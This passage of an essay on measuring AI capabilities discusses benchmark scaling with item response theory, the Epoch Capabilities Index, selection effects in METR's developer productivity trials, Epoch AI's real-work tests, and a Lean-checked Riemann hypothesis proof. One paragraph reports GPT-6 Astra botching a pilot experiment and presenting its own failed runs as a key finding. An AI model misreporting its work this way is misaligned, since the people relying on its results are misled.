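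Kearns describes these predictions as generalising to new benchmarks, but the tasks all came from one collection and were all multiple choice. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they shared a method. We can't tell from this experiment how well the estimated abilities would predict performance at writing essays or working with tools.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can also use latent ability to compare models that have taken different tests. An old model may score zero on every current benchmark, while a new one scores nearly 100% on every old benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, links the two models through the models and benchmarks in between. It gives each model one number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. These work like θ, *b* and *a* in item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

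Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 1, and three models get these scores:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% | Not tested |
| Model B | Not tested | 50% | 12% |
| Model C | Not tested | Not tested | 50% |

A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 12% means that it is 2 units lower. Benchmark 2 is therefore 2 units above Model A and level with Model B. Benchmark 3 is another 2 units up and level with Model C. So Model C is 4 units above Model A, although the two models have no test in common.

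An error in one score affects every estimate further along the chain. If faulty marking had cut Model B's score on Benchmark 3 from 27% to 12%, the true gap between B and C would be 1 unit instead of 2. The index would then put Model C a unit too high, even though Model C was tested correctly. When models share more tests, the result depends less on any single score, and Epoch AI leaves out models tested on fewer than four benchmarks.

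The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Before combining the scores, Epoch AI corrects for guessing, so a score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. It also corrects for known faults in the benchmarks. For example, it raised scores on the first version of the main part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, because 43% of the problems contained errors.

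For a model tested under several settings, the index uses the highest score on each benchmark. This suits a reader who wants to know what a model can do at its best, but it may favour models tested more often.

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. A model that excels at coding and one that excels at mathematics could have the same index score, but a software company should still prefer the first. Epoch AI acknowledges that one number is an oversimplification. The score is most useful for following progress over several years, when the differences between generations of models are much larger than the differences in their particular strengths.

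### Comparing models that have mastered a test

The index needs harder benchmarks as models improve, because two models that both score 100% may be far apart in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the difference still shows in how the models write out their work to reach those answers.

The researchers did this retrospectively. They took questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and treated a question as mastered if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then collected newer models' correct solutions to those questions, including their reasoning and tool use. They tried to predict the newer models' ability on the harder questions from these solutions alone. They had measured that ability separately using item response theory.

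| Method of prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| AI judge compares two models' solutions | 0.26 |
| Simple features of the text, such as its length | 0.86 |
| Numerical summary of the text's content (an embedding) | 1.01 |
| AI judge gives each solution a mark | 1.01 |
| Average ability of the older models | 1.37 |

Only the paired comparisons were significantly better overall than assuming every new model was as good as the average older one. They reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and a model has an even chance of solving it, a half-unit error would change the predicted chance to about 62% or 38%.

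Having the judge mark each solution separately worked much worse, even though the judge had similar material to read. This fits Anand's finding that AI judges are more consistent when they choose between two answers.

Which evidence was useful varied by subject. Hiding the models' use of tools raised the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference in coding. Paired comparisons were significantly better than the simple average only in cybersecurity and coding. In science and mathematics, they did no better than the average in four of the ten half-years tested.

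The worst failure came in early 2025, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Judges calibrated on older models underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37. Anyone who used this method to decide whether a new kind of model needed stronger safeguards could have made a serious mistake.

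### How the choice of tests and models affects the result

A critic could apply Eddington's test to BenchMIRT. Ai2 analyzed six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks and found a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, which someone might have predicted from the list of benchmarks alone. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis from scratch, but this doesn't answer the objection because it used the same benchmarks.

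The findings about individual benchmarks are stronger evidence. BBQ was listed as a safety test, so nobody could have inferred from the list that its scores would correlate so closely with reasoning ability. Desai and colleagues found the same thing with a different set of benchmarks.

A different selection of benchmarks can lead to different inferred abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Ai2's single safety dimension came from other tests and models, so it needn't conflict with this result. Neither analysis shows how many kinds of safety there are.

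The choice of models also affects the correlation between benchmark scores. Suppose a researcher tests equal numbers of old and new models on mathematics and writing, and the new models score 20 points higher on average in both subjects. Within each generation, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between the subjects is 0. Across all the models, the correlation is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, because the gap between generations contributes a variance of 100 and the differences within each generation contribute 25.

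A factor analysis of the combined data would find a strong general ability. The newer models would indeed be better at both subjects, but their mathematics scores would not show which of them writes best. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the analysis within each generation. Desai and colleagues did this for models from before and after October 2024, and their main findings held in both groups.

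No statistical method can recover an ability that none of the tests require, such as writing a long report when every benchmark uses short answers. The missing ability doesn't affect any of the existing scores, so a researcher can't tell from a good fit to those scores that it is missing.

### Predicting results on new kinds of test

The strongest available check on a latent ability is whether it predicts results on a kind of test that wasn't used to estimate it, and that test should differ in format as well as content. In the mechanical and electrical example, scores on one subject accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores on the other when both tests used the same format (0.635²), but only 22% when the formats differed (0.47²). A researcher who checked predictions only within one format would have thought the underlying ability was nearly twice as informative as it was.

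Most checks so far are easier than this. BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-back results correctly, against 70% for a baseline, but those results came from the same 16 benchmarks. Kearns predicted new tasks in a familiar format. The transcript study predicted harder questions, some of them from different benchmarks, but only in subjects already used for calibration.

A latent ability should also predict results better than a simpler measure does. Ai2 found that a benchmark's plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on held-out questions, so BenchMIRT adds nothing for someone who only wants that ranking. It is more useful for finding out why a model did badly on BBQ.

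Even a successful prediction doesn't prove that the researcher has named the ability correctly. A factor called "reasoning" might predict scores on new logic puzzles because it reflects model size, which would also predict scores on a history quiz. The researcher should therefore also predict where the ability won't help. If the factor predicts the history scores just as well as the puzzle scores, "reasoning" is probably the wrong name for it.

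## Evidence from use outside tests

Evidence for a latent ability is more convincing if the ability predicts results on an unfamiliar kind of test, and the evidence least like a test comes from people using models for their own work. A programmer chooses a bug because it needs fixing, not because software can grade the answer or last year's models failed it. Real use can therefore reveal abilities and weaknesses that benchmarks miss. But people choose which jobs to give an AI, which attempts to abandon and which results to talk about, so evidence from use has its own selection effects.

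### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, which also ran the maintainers' reviews of AI-written code mentioned earlier. Sixteen developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

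Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. People can therefore think a model is speeding up their work when it is slowing them down.

The slowdown is consistent with the good scores that models were getting on coding benchmarks at the time. Those benchmarks tested whether a model could write code that passed automatic tests, whereas METR measured whether a model saved time for someone who already knew the project well. A model that solves a problem can still waste time if the developer has to check and repair its work. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. The result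 might have been different for beginners, or for experts working on unfamiliar code.

AI's effect might also have been different for tasks that the developers kept out of the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as well-defined tasks, although AI might have helped more with those.

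This is one person's account, but a modest amount of such selection could change the conclusion. Suppose the withheld tasks would have taken up a third of the developers' time without AI, and that AI would have halved the time they took. Over all the work, the time with AI would be

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.19 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 \approx 0.96$$

of the time without it, a saving of 4% instead of a 19% slowdown. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit. It can't correct for the ones they don't.

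### The tasks that developers kept back

METR (2026) ran into this problem on a larger scale when it repeated the experiment with newer tools. The second study began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. When AI was allowed, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

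Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than we'd expect from chance alone, given the width of the two intervals. But the first figure covers all 16 original developers, the second covers only the ten who returned, and both depend on which tasks the developers submitted.

METR now regards its study's data as an unreliable guide to how much AI helps, because the study was losing the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided any problem that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

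METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

Selection of this kind can make a better tool look worse. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. An early model saves 60% of the time on 20 of them and 5% on the other 80. The developer submits everything, and the study correctly finds an average saving of 16%. A later model saves 80% on 40 tasks and 5% on the other 60, so the true average saving is 35%. But the developer won't risk having to do those 40 tasks by hand and submits only the other 60, so the study finds a saving of 5%.

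The selection in METR's study was much milder than this, since it seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real benefit. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they did, because its participants were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. They could still have been right about which tasks it helped with most, which would be enough to support METR's conclusion. METR could test this by checking whether AI saved more time on the submitted tasks where developers expected it to save more.

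A different problem arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison between the groups, whereas withheld tasks limit what the result applies to. Suppose developers expect 20 tasks to be equally long, and AI would halve the time each one takes. Ten go to each group. In each group, five tasks would take two hours without AI and five would take ten, so the average would be six hours without AI and three with it. If developers give up on three of the long tasks in the group without AI, the average for the remaining seven is about 4.3 hours, and AI appears to save 30% of the time instead of 50%.

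Timing the work was also difficult. Some developers started on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to count. Others said that the quality of their code differed between the two conditions, or that they used AI to attempt different kinds of task. Hours saved on a fixed list of tasks wouldn't measure the value of that extra work.

Reanalysing the data can show how much these choices matter but can't recover the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the speedup at between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. To explore what selection might have hidden, it also uses values that deliberately lean towards high speedups, which give an overall figure of 20%. The author warns against treating this figure as a best guess.

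### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's regular tasks alone, rather than whether AI speeds people up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round from October 2026 in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and drafting short research reports. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task, without human help.

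In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. But the paper says that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. A report that meets 13 of 20 requirements leaves seven problems for somebody to find and fix, and those seven may be the hardest.

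GPT-6 Astra made a basic evaluation error when asked to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models, including the two in the title. Those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six met the standard for an employee.

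The two results are compatible because no score on the index corresponds to an acceptable employee, so even the highest-scoring model may not be good enough for a particular job. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on both kinds of test, at least in October, when the leaders on Epoch AI's tasks were also near the top of the index. The order of models with close scores was less consistent. Epoch AI's published figures put GPT-6 Astra two or three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two roughly tied on the work tasks.

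A model's benchmark rank also depends on the field tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and left out government and real estate, so a different choice of fields could have produced a different winner.

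Epoch AI's tasks are selected too. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do. But if evaluators keep removing them, no model will ever seem able to do the job, however much of it the staff have handed over to models. Evaluators should report the number of tasks removed beside the score.

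The Center for AI Safety avoids this by using a fixed list of projects in its Remote Labor Index. The projects are real freelance jobs, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the index's release did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the increase reflects progress in both the models and the software around them.

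### A problem with no answer key

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. No benchmark of solved questions could have included it, because nobody had proved or disproved it.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step without being given the answer in advance. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecked every file with Lean's core program. A second, independently written program then checked the parts that the theorems depend on. None of the checks found an error.

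Such a check is valuable because people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). But the check doesn't explain why the proof works. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to the proof was already 265 pages long and still unfinished.

Open problems also prevent the most common form of mimicry, in which a model passes a published exam by remembering the answers, because there is no existing proof to remember. The model can still draw on what others have written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions one number theorist's view that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Knowing that literature and combining its results are part of the ability that the proof demonstrates.

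Failures on open problems are much harder to interpret than failures on school exercises. We know that a school exercise has a solution and roughly how difficult it is, so a model that can't solve it probably lacks some skill. When a model fails to prove an open conjecture, the conjecture may be false, or so hard that no one will prove it for a century.

### What the human contributed

Torres cites Quanta Magazine's account of Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, which describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to Alpöge's own description, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude start in an easier area of mathematics, then directed it towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

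Clever Hans could answer only when his questioner knew the answer. Alpöge didn't know the proof, so he can't have given it away in the same way. But an expert can contribute a great deal without knowing the answer, by recognising which ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose a proof requires ten choices, and at each one the model suggests the right direction half the time. Working alone, with no way of noticing a mistake, it would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. If an expert rejects each wrong suggestion and asks for another, they would reach the same proof after about 20 suggestions on average.

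The proof therefore shows what Claude and Alpöge could do together. That matters to an official who worries about skilled people misusing a model, because those people would guide it too. The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude would do alone on another famous problem. To learn more about that, researchers could publish the full record of the conversations, or have similar experts work on comparable problems with a weaker model or no model.

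A result that came from a single prompt leaves much less room for human guidance, so it is better evidence of what the model can do alone. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from one prompt each. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many problems OpenAI tried and how many times it ran each prompt.

How much unreported failures matter depends on the claim. Nobody produces a valid proof of a deep theorem by luck, so one checked success is enough to show that a system can find such a proof, even if a thousand other attempts failed. But someone deciding whether to pay for another attempt needs to know how many failed.

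Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis within days of a report that Claude Fable 5.2 couldn't do ordinary work at Epoch AI to the standard of an employee. The different conditions make this contrast less strange. The mathematician working with Claude had months, could discard any number of bad ideas, and needed only one argument that passed a computer check. At Epoch AI, the model had one attempt, without help, and people judged its work partly on taste.

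### Reports of what worked

Most evidence from use is much less systematic than METR's trials. When Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, got early access to Fable 5.2, he first asked it to create "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) prints the prompt, says that the result came from a single attempt, and discusses where the model falls short, so readers can see how he chose the example. The example still shows the model's best work rather than its typical work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the model isn't appreciably better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference shows mainly on hard, complex or long tasks.

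The reports that reach the public are also a biased sample of what people tried. Suppose users describe 20% of their successes online but only 2% of their failures. If a model succeeds at 30% of the tasks people give it, about 81% of the reports will be positive. If it succeeds at 60%, about 94% will be, so a model that succeeds twice as often looks only slightly better. The bias can also favor failures, since absurd mistakes may be more fun to share than competent work. Companies bias the sample further when they choose which customers' testimonials to publish, much as developers choose which version of a model to put on a leaderboard.

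Publishing the number of attempts removes much of the uncertainty about how often a method works. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, or 11%, attached to their targets in the laboratory. If OpenAI had announced only the 35, readers could not have told whether the method works nearly every time or one time in a thousand. Readers would also benefit from knowing whether the 322 were all the designs the model produced or the most promising of a larger number.

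### How to make field evidence stronger

Researchers can stop participants from choosing the tasks by setting the tasks themselves. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, every programmer had to build the same simple web server as quickly as possible, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the researchers had to pick a task that was short and easy to describe, which is the same limitation that benchmarks have.

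A compromise is to draw tasks at random from an existing list, such as a software project's open bug reports. The tasks would be real, and neither the developer nor the researcher would have picked them. The researchers should then count every task they drew, including those a developer refused or abandoned, and report how many of these were in each group.

METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more developers to accept some work without AI. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part, and the comparison would be less precise because developers differ so much in speed.

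Where random assignment isn't practical, the best alternative is a complete log. A company that wants to show its model can do original mathematics could publish a list of 50 open problems before it starts, then report every attempt, its cost and any human help. Five solutions from that list would be much stronger evidence than five solutions announced only after they were found. Logs of ordinary use would show which jobs people gave up on, but would miss those they never thought to give an AI.

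Careful field studies also take time, and the tools change in the meantime. The participant who described withholding tasks from METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite the trial's result three months later. METR began its second study in August 2025. When it reported in February 2026, it already believed that developers were getting more help from AI than its earlier results suggested.
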